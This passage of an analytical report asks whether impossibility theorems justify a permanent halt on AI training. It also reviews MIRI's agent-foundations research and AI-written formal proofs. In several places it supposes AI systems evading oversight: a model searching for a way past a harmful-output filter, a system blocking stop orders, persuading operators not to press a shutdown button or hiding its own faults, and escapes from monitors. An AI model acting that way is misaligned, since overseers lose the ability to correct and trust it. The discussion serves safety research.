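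The seL4 kernel is a better counterexample, because it does run arbitrary programs. Its developers proved that no program can change memory without permission, whatever it computes. They could prove this without predicting what each program will do, because the kernel restricts what programs can do. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave unpredictably. Even if such an AI's behaviour as a whole is unpredictable, people could still prove particular facts about it, as they have for programs running on seL4.

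The definition of containment is also stricter than safety requires, because the control strategy must never block a harmless action. A checker could instead approve only programs it can prove harmless within an hour and reject the rest. It would reject HaltHarm with Goldbach's computation, perhaps needlessly, but it would never approve a harmful program as long as its definition of harm was right. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people can use approximate methods, but say the best they can hope for is a small but positive error rate. However, the errors could all be needless rejections, and a decision-maker who tolerates some risk doesn't need an error rate of zero.

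Alfonseca and colleagues make the fairer point that practical confidence in everyday software wouldn't obviously carry over to a superintelligence that adapts as it learns. People safely launch smartphone apps without any proof that they won't set off a nuclear war. CSER agrees that complex programs can have unintended consequences that are hard to predict. This unpredictability is a reason to demand strong evidence before a restart, but it doesn't follow from the halting problem.

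### What it costs to build a checkable system

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) turns CSER's reply into a design rule. It proposes that developers start from parts they have proved to have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, instead of testing a finished system. For instance, if each part turns a number between 0 and 1 into another number between 0 and 1, so does any chain of such parts. There are infinitely many such chains, and the property is proved for all of them.

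Things that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, two car chargers that each draw 60% of a cable's capacity will overload it if they run at the same time. A developer would have to find a property that implies safety and still holds when things are combined.

Melo and colleagues also want every system to halt. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always does, because it consists of a fixed number of calculations. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker might never stop, so developers cut it off after a set number of tokens. An agent that calls the model again and again adds another loop, which needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that eventually forces the whole system into a final state that it can't leave. Alternatively, developers could give the agent a utility function with a growing penalty for time:

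*U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *αe*^(*βt*),

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s*, *t* is the time spent, and *α* and *β* set the size and growth of the penalty. Suppose rewards never exceed 100, *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.1 per hour. A project worth 100 that takes 40 hours yields about 45, but one that takes 50 hours yields −48. After about 46 hours the penalty exceeds any possible reward. The utility function works only if the agent really maximises it, which is doubtful for a trained network, whereas an external counter stops the agent whatever its preferences.

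A time limit reduces capability little, since a developer could set it at a year. It also achieves little by itself, because a program can send a disastrous command in its first second and then halt. But the limit makes alignment decidable, meaning that some procedure could settle in finite time whether the system is aligned. If the input has *L* bits, the procedure can try all 2^*L* possible inputs. Melo and colleagues stress that this may be hopelessly slow and that a decidable system can still be misaligned. They would like the number of cases to be closer to 2⁸⁰ than to 2^1,000,000, the number of possible states of a 125-kilobyte memory.

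Real computers have finite memory, so the main obstacle is the size of the search, not the halting problem. Developers can shorten the search by making the network smaller, limiting its inputs or giving it a narrower job, but these restrictions reduce capability. The image classifiers trained to be provably robust were less accurate even on ordinary pictures.

Melo and colleagues offer one way to keep a large model. A second program, the judge, reviews each answer and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system therefore never gives an answer that the judge rejects, but it needs extra computation and loses some answers. The difficulty then lies in writing the judge. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient external filter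 can reliably separate harmful prompts or answers from harmless ones. This is a worst-case result about models built for the proof, and it leaves open how well filters work on typical models. The worst case deserves more attention than usual here, though, because a model trying to get past a filter might search for it.

### The cost of agreeing on what people want

A checker needs a definition of harm, and people would have to agree on one. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asks how much communication it takes for people and AI systems to agree on a list of objectives. Each of *N* agents, some human and some artificial, estimates how well each of *M* objectives is being met, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents agree if, with high probability, no two of their estimates for the same objective differ by more than *ε*.

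Nayebi assumes that the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and communicate without interference. He proves that even then, some cases require a number of bits at least proportional to

*MN*² log(1/*ε*).

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Tightening the precision *ε* from 0.01 to 0.001 raises it by only 50%.

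The minimum is larger for a certain class of methods in which each message changes beliefs only gradually and the agents first work out a shared starting point. It then grows in proportion to

*MN*²(*Dν* + log(1/*ε*)),

where *ν* measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are and *D* is the number of different states of the world that an objective has to distinguish. *D* can become enormous. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million states, and forty give about a trillion. Agents with limited computing power, which learn by sampling the world, can fare much worse still. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, Nayebi's summary of his work, mentions an example in which such agents would need more resources than there are atoms in the observable universe.

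These are worst-case results. Each proof constructs objectives and initial beliefs for which agreement requires a lot of communication, but people with similar beliefs and simple objectives might agree quickly. Nayebi also gives a method by which the idealised agents always reach agreement after a finite number of messages, so his results don't show that agreement is impossible. Agreement also doesn't guarantee safety, since everyone could agree on a wrong estimate.

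Nayebi nevertheless concludes that encoding all human values is intractable. One reader of his summary objected that a model already learns from around 10¹⁵ bits of text. If human values can mostly be inferred from that text, people might only need to point the model to them. Nayebi replied that the bound applies wherever the bits come from, and the reader answered that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

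A rough calculation supports the reader on the first bound. Nayebi notes that people mainly need AI systems to agree with them, not with one another, so the bound grows with *N* instead of *N*². For 1,000 objectives, 8 billion people and an *ε* of 0.01, the formula then gives about 5 × 10¹³ bits, a twentieth of the number in the training text. This ignores the bound's unknown constant, and a lower bound doesn't show that so few bits would be enough. But the calculation does show that a large number of people and objectives doesn't by itself make agreement infeasible. Nayebi considers *D* the bigger problem in practice, and the reader's objection doesn't address it.

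Nayebi's result about sampling comes closest to describing typical systems. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of dangerous situation, each appearing once in a million samples. A developer who trains or tests on 100,000 random samples would, on average, miss about 905 of them. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which a system scores well in ways its designers didn't intend, is inevitable somewhere in a large enough space of situations. Whether the system does anything terrible in the missed situations depends on the system.

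Nayebi recommends choosing a small set of values for each use, or a target that almost everyone can accept, such as corrigibility. He would concentrate tests on safety-critical situations instead of spreading them evenly. In his companion work on corrigibility, he advises restricting the class of agents or auditing them repeatedly. All of this is advice about how to build AI systems, so it would be odd to cite his barriers as grounds for never building them.

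### Yampolskiy's case that AI is uncontrollable

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy draws the conclusion that Nayebi avoids. According to Alfonseca and colleagues, he wrote in 2012 that nobody should let an AI out of its box under any circumstances. In *On Controllability of AI*, he argues that people can't fully control an advanced AI, and that those who believe otherwise bear the burden of proof.

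One of Yampolskiy's arguments concerns a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. If the car obeys literally, it stops in the middle of the motorway. If it interprets the order sensibly, it pulls over at the first safe place. If it tries to work out what she wants, it may guess that she needs a toilet and drive to a rest stop. And if she has delegated her decisions to it, it may take her to the gym without an order because it has decided she needs exercise. Literal obedience is dangerous, and each step away from it leaves the passenger with less control. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement provides both complete safety and complete control.

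He also offers a paradox in which somebody orders a perfectly obedient AI to disobey. The AI is disobedient whether or not it follows the order. The rest of his argument relies on people being unable to predict every action of a system more intelligent than they are, fully understand its explanations, or verify it with a verifier that doesn't need verification itself.

The paradox proves only that no system can obey every conceivable order, and a corrigible agent needs only to accept correction and shutdown. The passenger's dilemma is more serious, but a designer can let the car choose where to stop and still fit a switch that cuts the motor. Most of the limits in the collection rule out complete prediction, explanation or verification, which people rarely need. Someone who plays a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can be sure that it won't move a rook diagonally. The replies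 of CSER and Melo and colleagues apply here too, because limits on what people can do for every system, even taken together, don't limit what they can do for a well-chosen one.

Yampolskiy is more persuasive about the burden of proof. A developer who wants to restart would expose other people to a risk, so it's reasonable to expect the developer to show that control is good enough. But this principle about who should provide evidence doesn't imply that the evidence can never exist.

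Another version of the impossibility argument relies less on computability. In the comments on *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic objects that a powerful aligned agent would steer the world deliberately instead of leaving the outcome to selection effects. The poster replies that this assumes an ability the agent would lack. Another comment adds that aligning an AI's effects on the outside world requires feedback loops, so any formal scheme must cope with very complex machinery. That complexity is real, but proving impossibility would require showing that no feedback loop could keep the errors small enough, and the exchange doesn't show this.

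### What would justify a permanent halt?

Conservation of energy is an example of a decisive impossibility result, although it is a law supported by experiment rather than a theorem. It is decisive because it covers every machine that anybody could build and rules out exactly what inventors of perpetual motion machines promise, which is more energy out than in. An examiner can therefore be confident that such a machine won't work before studying its gears.

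To justify a permanent halt in the same way, a theorem would have to cover every design worth building and rule out a degree of safety that people actually need. If *B* is the set of designs worth building and *t* is the highest risk of catastrophe that the decision-makers tolerate, it would have to establish that

for every *x* in *B*, the risk from building *x* is greater than *t*.

The containment theorem shows only that no checker is right about every program, so the risk can still be low. If 999 of 1,000 designs are harmless and no one can tell which one is dangerous, a developer who picks at random runs a 0.1% risk. Decision-makers who don't know what share of designs is harmless may well want to keep training halted, but their reason would be that ignorance, which doesn't depend on the theorem.

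| Result | Why it falls short | What it would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues on containment | Some programs defeat any checker | No capable design admits a good enough safety argument |
| Ball and colleagues on filtering | Some models defeat efficient external filters | Every useful model does, even with help from containment and inspection of its weights |
| Nayebi on agreement | Some sets of objectives are very expensive to agree on | Even the few objectives needed to avoid catastrophe are too expensive |
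| Yampolskiy on control | Complete control is unattainable | Control good enough to keep the risk below *t* is unattainable |

None of these results comes close to the last column. Even stating such a theorem would be difficult, because it would require a mathematical definition of every design worth building, including designs nobody has thought of yet. The theorem's assumptions could also be wrong. A sensible treaty would therefore let the parties reopen the question, making the halt indefinite rather than permanent.

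Narrower impossibility results are more useful. Thornley's theorems, for example, rule out only agents with certain preferences. A decision-maker who accepted that a model met the theorems' conditions could refuse to resume training it and still approve a different design.

An impossibility theorem can also make a halt permanent by accident, if the condition for resuming requires something nobody can provide. Small changes in the condition's wording make a large difference to whether it can be met.

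| Condition for resuming | Can anyone meet it? |
|---|---|
| A method decides correctly, for every possible AI system, whether it is safe | No, because of the halting problem |
| A method never approves an unsafe system | Yes, by rejecting everything |
| A method never approves an unsafe system and does approve at least one frontier model | Nobody knows |
| The developer proves that one particular system meets a stated specification | It depends on the system and the specification |

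The first condition would turn a conditional pause into a permanent ban, although it sounds like a reasonable demand for a reliable test. Some parties might sign it without realizing this, and others might insist on it for that reason. PauseAI's condition is less likely to have this effect, because a single provable design could meet it. Drafters can avoid the problem by requiring evidence about the system the developer wants to train and by allowing a stated probability of error.

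People enforcing a ban would face the same problem if they demanded a perfect test for violations. Alfonseca and colleagues infer from Rice's theorem that no test can recognise superintelligence in every program. Sanders and Casar's bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, so its inspectors could never have a perfect test, though they could still catch most violations. MIRI's draft treaty mostly avoids the difficulty by limiting computing power, which inspectors can measure without predicting what any program will do.

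## Why did MIRI judge that its theory would not arrive in time?

Even if no theorem rules out safe superintelligence, the theory developers need to build it may take too long to find. MIRI, which produced the 2015 corrigibility paper, came to believe this about its own field. It made mathematical theory its main focus in 2013, but by 2023 it ranked research below policy and public communication. A halt would give theorists more time, so anyone deciding how long to halt, or what to wait for, needs to know whether MIRI lacked only time.

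### What the program set out to solve

The 2013 program, which MIRI later named agent foundations, seeks a mathematical theory of goal-directed agents. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the plan and six supporting papers, including the one on corrigibility. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that even extensive testing can't justify confidence in a smarter-than-human system unless people also understand precisely why it should behave well.

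Soares and Fallenstein wanted foundations for general intelligence similar to those of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches a tree of every possible continuation. No computer can search the whole tree, but the idea explains what practical chess programs are approximating. Soares and Fallenstein thought smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away.

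One of their problems is how an agent should reason about a world that includes the agent itself. In Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, a predictor receives one bit at a time and considers every computer program that could be producing the bits. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Suppose the predictor has seen "01" ten times in a row. If a 12-bit program repeats "01" forever and a 25-bit program prints the same 20 bits and then only ones, the first gets 8,192 (2¹³) times the weight of the second, so the predictor expects a 0 next.

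Solomonoff's predictor is outside the world it predicts, whereas a real AI system runs on hardware inside the world. Soares and Fallenstein recount an experiment in which a search program was used to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program's design turned tracks on the circuit board into a radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A model of the circuit without its surroundings would have missed this solution. An agent inside the world should consider only worlds that contain it, but Soares and Fallenstein could not say which worlds those are or how to weigh them by simplicity.

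Another problem is how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. It can't predict everything the successor will do, so it needs general grounds for trust. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove from certain axioms that an action is safe, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It must first prove the general principle that any action the axioms prove safe really is safe. But a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that a set of axioms can prove "if these axioms prove *s*, then *s* is true" only if it already proves *s*. The agent could therefore prove the general principle only if its axioms already proved every action safe, including disastrous ones. It can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms, but then each generation must use weaker axioms than the last.

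People face a version of this problem when they decide whether to rely on an AI system. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) describes the general question as when one intelligence can trust another, and hopes that an answer would show when people are justified in trusting AI.

The program's best-known result is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. For example, it should learn to give about a 10% probability to the claim that some very distant digit of π is a 7. No efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against these probabilities while risking a limited amount. The method also learns to rely on its own later probabilities, which partly answers the question about successors. However, it is far too slow to use.

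MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) describes a later framework, infra-Bayesianism, for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong. It could matter for guaranteed safe AI because Bengio and colleagues' guardrail theorem requires the true theory to be among the candidates.

A developer cannot learn from any of this how to train a safe network. Soares and Fallenstein had argued that theorists could already work out precisely what problem a system should solve, but could not explain why a practical system solves it until such systems existed.

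### The change of course

In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to engineering-heavy research, most of it unpublished. It wanted to build AI on foundations other than gradient descent, the method that developers use to adjust a network's weights. In the 2020 update, Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote that this project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. The work had also moved too slowly, given how soon they thought human-level AI might arrive.

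Soares was not referring to agent foundations, which had continued alongside the newer project. The same update lists infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's work on the boundary between an agent and its world as MIRI's most interesting public research of the year.

In January 2024 MIRI said it thought the whole alignment field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in late 2023, the median forecast put human-level AI nine years away. Politicians and the public had also taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) expresses hope for international agreements that would slow frontier AI long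 enough to find "some realistic path forward".

In June 2024 MIRI announced that it was parting ways with its agent foundations team. It said that Yudkowsky and Soares had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI called the team's work "stellar" and had considered giving the team a new focus or sponsoring it as an independent group. Demski, a team member, wrote that MIRI had eliminated the team.

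MIRI's leaders have kept to the new course. At the end of 2024, MIRI wrote that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argued against building superintelligence in a book, and MIRI published its draft treaty. But in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee giving a personal opinion called the team a "slam dunk" at the time and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. The employee said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but, by contrast, had produced essentially nothing.

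### Which of MIRI's reasons would survive a halt?

MIRI's pessimism combines several claims, and a long halt would affect each of them differently.

**AI capabilities advanced too fast.** A halt to frontier training removes this reason for as long as the halt lasts. MIRI's January 2024 wording is consistent with this, since MIRI doubted that alignment research would have time to succeed if policy failed to provide more time.

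**Few people worked on the problem.** One reader of the January update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed their own approach to it. MIRI did not try to expand its agent foundations team in 2021 and 2022. A halt would leave time to train more theorists, but somebody would have to pay them. More money is available now than before. Resolution, a new nonprofit that combines alignment theory with experiments, reports in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* a grant about 21 times as large as MIRI's spending in 2020, the year MIRI spent the most between 2019 and 2023. Because Resolution also does experiments, only part of the grant will pay for theory.

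**The problem is hard.** MIRI's leaders disagree about how hard. Soares has described alignment as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, perhaps somewhat trickier than physics. He became less hopeful because nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts. Yudkowsky has said he no longer believes that civilisation as it stands would solve alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work. He thinks a halt of that length would be too short unless people first found a way to make themselves more intelligent. Soares also wants human enhancement to come first.

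**The approach may have been wrong.** More time would then help other approaches but not this one. In an online discussion of the June announcement, a reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would drop research that could use the extra time. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, although he thought the research did more good than harm. So the deadline may not fully explain MIRI's decision.

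A simple model shows why it matters which claim is doing the work. Let *k* be the probability that an approach can succeed at all, and let *m* be the average number of years it would take if it can. If a workable approach is equally likely to succeed in any year, the chance of a solution within *y* years is

*k*(1 − *e*^(−*y*/*m*)).

More researchers would reduce *m*, and a halt would increase *y*. Neither would change *k*, and the chance of success cannot exceed *k*. The values below are invented.

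| View of the approach | *k* | *m* | Solved within 9 years | Solved within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising but slow | 0.5 | 40 | 10% | 32% |
| Promising, with twice the pace of research | 0.5 | 20 | 18% | 43% |
| Probably wrong, but quick if right | 0.11 | 4 | 10% | 11% |

On the views in both the first and last rows, success within nine years is very unlikely. A 40-year halt would triple the chance of success on the first view but make almost no difference on the last. MIRI's public statements are mostly about whether theory will arrive in time, so it's unclear from them which of these views its leaders hold.

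Yudkowsky also says that today's institutions can't tell real alignment work from bogus work, a problem that a halt would not remove. MIRI likewise warns in its January update that regulators may struggle to determine when it is safe to proceed.

### Would a halt bring back the years before GPT-3?

AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in a 2023 debate that a pause would make alignment research worse. People rarely get a complex system right the first time, so researchers need to try their methods on capable models, see what goes wrong and correct it. A pause would limit them to the models they already have, which at the time meant GPT-4 or weaker.

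Belrose supports this with the field's history. Before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI system to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy on the LessWrong forum and occasionally ran toy experiments. She thinks this work taught them very little about aligning powerful AI and may even have done harm by spreading misleading ideas, such as that AI systems would rigidly maximise a utility function. She writes that MIRI has admitted its efforts utterly failed, and that many people now see the research program behind the off-switch game as mostly irrelevant to modern networks. She expects that during a pause, plausible but false speculation would again become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute it.

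Her complaint about theory without experiments is strong. The corrigibility theorems assume stable preferences, and only tests on real models showed how much a change of wording can alter whether a model accepts shutdown. Soares and Fallenstein themselves said that half of the task had to wait for practical systems.

She is less convincing about what a halt would do now. MIRI's 2020 admission concerned the attempt to replace gradient descent, not theory in general, though its leaders later lost hope in agent foundations too. Besides lacking capable models, the early years differed from the present because the field was small and much of MIRI's work was secret. Demski believes the secrecy slowed the work by cutting researchers off from feedback. We can't tell from this history how much each of these factors mattered.

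A halt on training would also leave existing models in place. If one began in late 2026, researchers could spend years studying models far more capable than GPT-4, provided the rules let them run these models. Resolution plans to use theory and experiments to check each other. Its founders note that their proofs will cover settings so simplified that an experiment could always add confidence.

Belrose's argument still applies to the last step, because during a halt nobody could test whether a method that works on existing models also works on stronger ones. In the discussion of her essay, she agreed that the open question is whether good behaviour in training generalises, and said the evidence from language models strongly suggested it would. That evidence comes only from existing models, which is a reason to want a theory of generalisation. If treaty parties raised their computing cap in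 small steps, researchers could test the theory on each new model.

### The researchers who disagreed or carried on

The reader who guessed that 10 to 20 people had tried to solve alignment also thought it could be solved within ten years, and perhaps much sooner. The reader worried that most alignment theorists had started from the same assumptions. A field can look stuck until somebody asks the question differently. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they thought carried light. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had many of the ideas behind special relativity, but Einstein supplied the missing concepts in 1905.

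This is a good reason not to infer from slow progress that a solution must be far away, but it is weak evidence that one will come within ten years, because people remember the fields that had an Einstein and forget those that stayed stuck. Einstein could also draw on decades of experiments with light and electricity, which fits Belrose's argument as well as the reader's.

Some MIRI staff dissented. In a note to the January 2024 update, Lisa Thiergart argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted MIRI to draw on agent foundations for theoretical frameworks that could support regulation. In an online discussion, a commenter agreed that the work MIRI had funded would probably yield little, but objected to extending that verdict to all theory about agents. The commenter was optimistic, for example, about incomplete preferences, the idea behind Thornley's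 POST agents.

Members of the former team kept working. Demski looked for grants and asked the public for donations. Gillen reports in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat joined a new agent foundations group at Resolution in 2026. The group is studying how minds form concepts and when agents can trust each other, and is looking for better foundations for game theory.

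Gillen, who belongs to the group, largely shares MIRI's view of the timing. He thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he generally prioritizes efforts to delay it over technical safety research. Unlike MIRI's leaders, he thinks this research deserves support in the meantime. Resolution's founders expect to settle for much less than a proof of safety. They aim for guarantees that hold under certain assumptions about training, but don't expect to prove those guarantees for neural networks themselves.

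### How much does the verdict say about a long halt?

MIRI's account of its own progress is credible, because it knew its unpublished research better than any outsider and a nonprofit that depends on donations has little to gain by announcing that its main project failed. Its forecasts deserve less trust. Yudkowsky and two others founded the organisation in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By about 2003 it had abandoned that view. A critic who had argued with MIRI since 2011 recalled that it was once overconfident about solving alignment quickly, and suspected that it had become overconfident that alignment was difficult.

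How strongly the lack of a solution counts against the approach depends on how long one expected a solution to take. Suppose that in 2013 somebody gave agent foundations a 50% chance of being workable, and thought that a workable approach would need 40 years on average. In the model above, eleven years without a solution should lower the 50% to about 43%. Had they expected it to need five years on average, the 50% should fall to about 10%. The 2014 agenda set no date for a solution and claimed only that its problems were concrete enough for immediate progress, so the smaller reduction seems fairer.

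MIRI's judgment is therefore more relevant to a short halt than a long one. Even on the more optimistic assumptions in the table's first row, the chance of a solution within two years is only about 2%. Decision-makers who plan a halt of that length shouldn't make its end depend on a new theory of agents. For a halt of several decades, they would have to estimate *k* themselves, and MIRI's statements about deadlines are little help with that.

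## Could AI-written proofs supply the missing theory?

MIRI's leaders doubted that alignment theory would arrive in time, but they formed that view when people still wrote nearly all proofs. AI systems now write proofs too. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, after about six weeks of work. If alignment theory could move that fast, even a short halt might be enough time to prove a theorem that supports resuming training.

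### From one result to hundreds

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* traces the change over six months. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a well-known question of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In September, it announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids. In October, it released hundreds of results at once. Understanding AI counts 706 results, and Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* counts 719 manuscripts.

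Few people expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved so soon. When Anthropic announced a partial result about prime numbers in August, Scientific American reported that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of the year.

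AI has also made it easier to translate mathematics into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In an account on skybrian-links, a mathematician recalls that in 2025 formalising one large area of number theory "seemed like a fantasy". In June 2026 an OpenAI employee guided ChatGPT to produce a complete formal version of the Erdős result. Mehta reports that AI agents from Axiom Math, a start-up, have since turned the 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean.

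### Who has checked the Riemann proof?

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would tightly limit how much the number of primes below a given number can differ from its expected value.

In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) describes the archive that Alpöge released instead of an ordinary paper. It contains 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines of code, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, so nobody has to read the 17 million lines to find out whether they are valid.

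Early reports about the proof conflict, mostly because it was checked so quickly. On 20 November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported no outside confirmation and suggested that checking could take weeks. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the communities that maintain Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The table shows the proof's status on 22 November.

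| Question | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it, and one build ran cut off from the network | Yes |
| Does it assume anything extra? | Volunteers searched for new axioms and unfinished steps | No, it uses only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Is every step valid? | Lean's own checker went through it file by file, and four separately written checkers went through the exported proof | Yes |
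| Does Lean's kernel accept the whole export in one run? | Two versions of the kernel, and the last stages of an official comparison run | Unfinished |
| Is the theorem the same as Mathlib's statement? | Two comparison tools | Yes |
| Does Mathlib's statement express Riemann's hypothesis? | Experts read the definitions | Yes |

The certificate lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but Maier reports that the kernel had neither accepted nor rejected the full export. The disagreement matters little, because the four other checkers had accepted the full export, and two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who published a log of the checks, put the chance that anything was wrong at "approximately zero". Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein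 of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

Alpöge also claims to have proved a generalised version of the hypothesis. His Lean theorems cover only one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, not the wider families that mathematicians often include under the same name.

Nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole proof. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand, according to a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* This may improve soon if *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) is right that one team has compressed the code to about 76,000 lines.

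The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each Millennium Prize Problem, hasn't decided whether to pay. Its president told the BBC that the rules predate AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Finke compared a treaty's list of open safety problems to these prizes. If the parties also copied the Clay rules, a proof that computers checked in a day could take more than two years to count under the treaty.

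### A short statement and a long proof

Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but people still have to confirm that the conclusion says what they meant. For the Riemann hypothesis this is fairly easy, because the statement fits on one line. For every complex number *s* other than 1, −2, −4, −6 and so on,

if ζ(*s*) = 0, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

A small mistake, such as writing "real number" instead of "complex number", could still have ruined the statement. The zeta function has no real zeros apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, so the statement would have been true only because no number satisfied its condition. Lean would have accepted a short proof of it, but mathematicians would have learned nothing about primes.

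There are good reasons to think the real statement has no such mistake. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported on the formal statement before there was a proof it could have been adjusted to fit. Their project also used the surrounding definitions to prove a known theorem about primes, which would have been hard if the definitions had been wrong.

The hypothesis is also equivalent to a claim that doesn't mention the zeta function at all. For every whole number *n* above 5,040, it says that

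σ(*n*) < *e*^*γ* *n* log log *n*,

where σ(*n*) is the sum of the numbers that divide *n*, and *γ* is a constant of about 0.577. For 10,080 the left side is 39,312 and the right side is about 39,878. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an earlier formalisation to derive this inequality, and that the combined result passed every stage of the official comparison. Someone who distrusted the definition of the zeta function could check this much simpler statement instead.

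The name "Navier–Stokes" can refer to several mathematical statements. The official problem asks for either a proof that smooth flows always stay smooth or an example of a flow that breaks down, and the example may include a smooth outside force. Hindustan Times describes OpenAI's September result as resolving a forced version. A breakdown under an outside force doesn't establish whether a fluid can break down without one, so a reader who knows only that somebody has "solved Navier–Stokes" may have the wrong theorem in mind.

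### Trying to write down "accepts shutdown"

No one has an agreed one-line statement that an AI system is safe. Even the narrower claim that a system accepts shutdown is hard to formalise. A first attempt might be that for every time *t*,

if a stop order arrives at time *t*, the system has halted by time *t* + 1.

A system that blocks every order before it arrives satisfies this formula. The author could replace "arrives" with "the operator presses the button", but a system could satisfy the new version by persuading the operator never to press it. So the author might add that the probability of a press must be the same as it would be if the system did nothing.

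That version rules out the persuasion, but it can also prevent the system from honestly reporting its own faults. Suppose the system discovers a fault in itself, and the operator will press the button with probability 0.9 if the system reports it and 0.1 if the system stays silent. Reporting the fault changes the probability, so the formula requires silence. The formula could include an exception for true reports, but a system can also manipulate an operator by choosing which true things to report.

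An AI system could prove theorems about any of these versions, and Lean could check every proof, but none would be the theorem the decision-makers wanted. The same difficulty arises in defining harm for a world model.

A safety theorem also differs from the Riemann proof in what it assumes. Alpöge's theorem depends only on the standard axioms, but a theorem about a trained network also needs assumptions about that network, and Lean can't check whether those are true. If the assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion can be proved from them. For example, a theorem might assume that the monitors detect every escape within a minute and, in a distant file, that some escapes go undetected for an hour. Lean would accept the proof, but the theorem wouldn't apply to any system, because none could satisfy both assumptions.

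Treaty drafters could guard against this by asking for a companion proof that at least one useful system meets all the assumptions. They could also require the developer to state the theorem in a separate short file that uses only definitions people have already vetted. The Lean community did this for the Riemann hypothesis. A safety theorem would need vetted definitions of operators, harm and the network's surroundings, which nobody has written yet.

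### Can AI write the definitions too?

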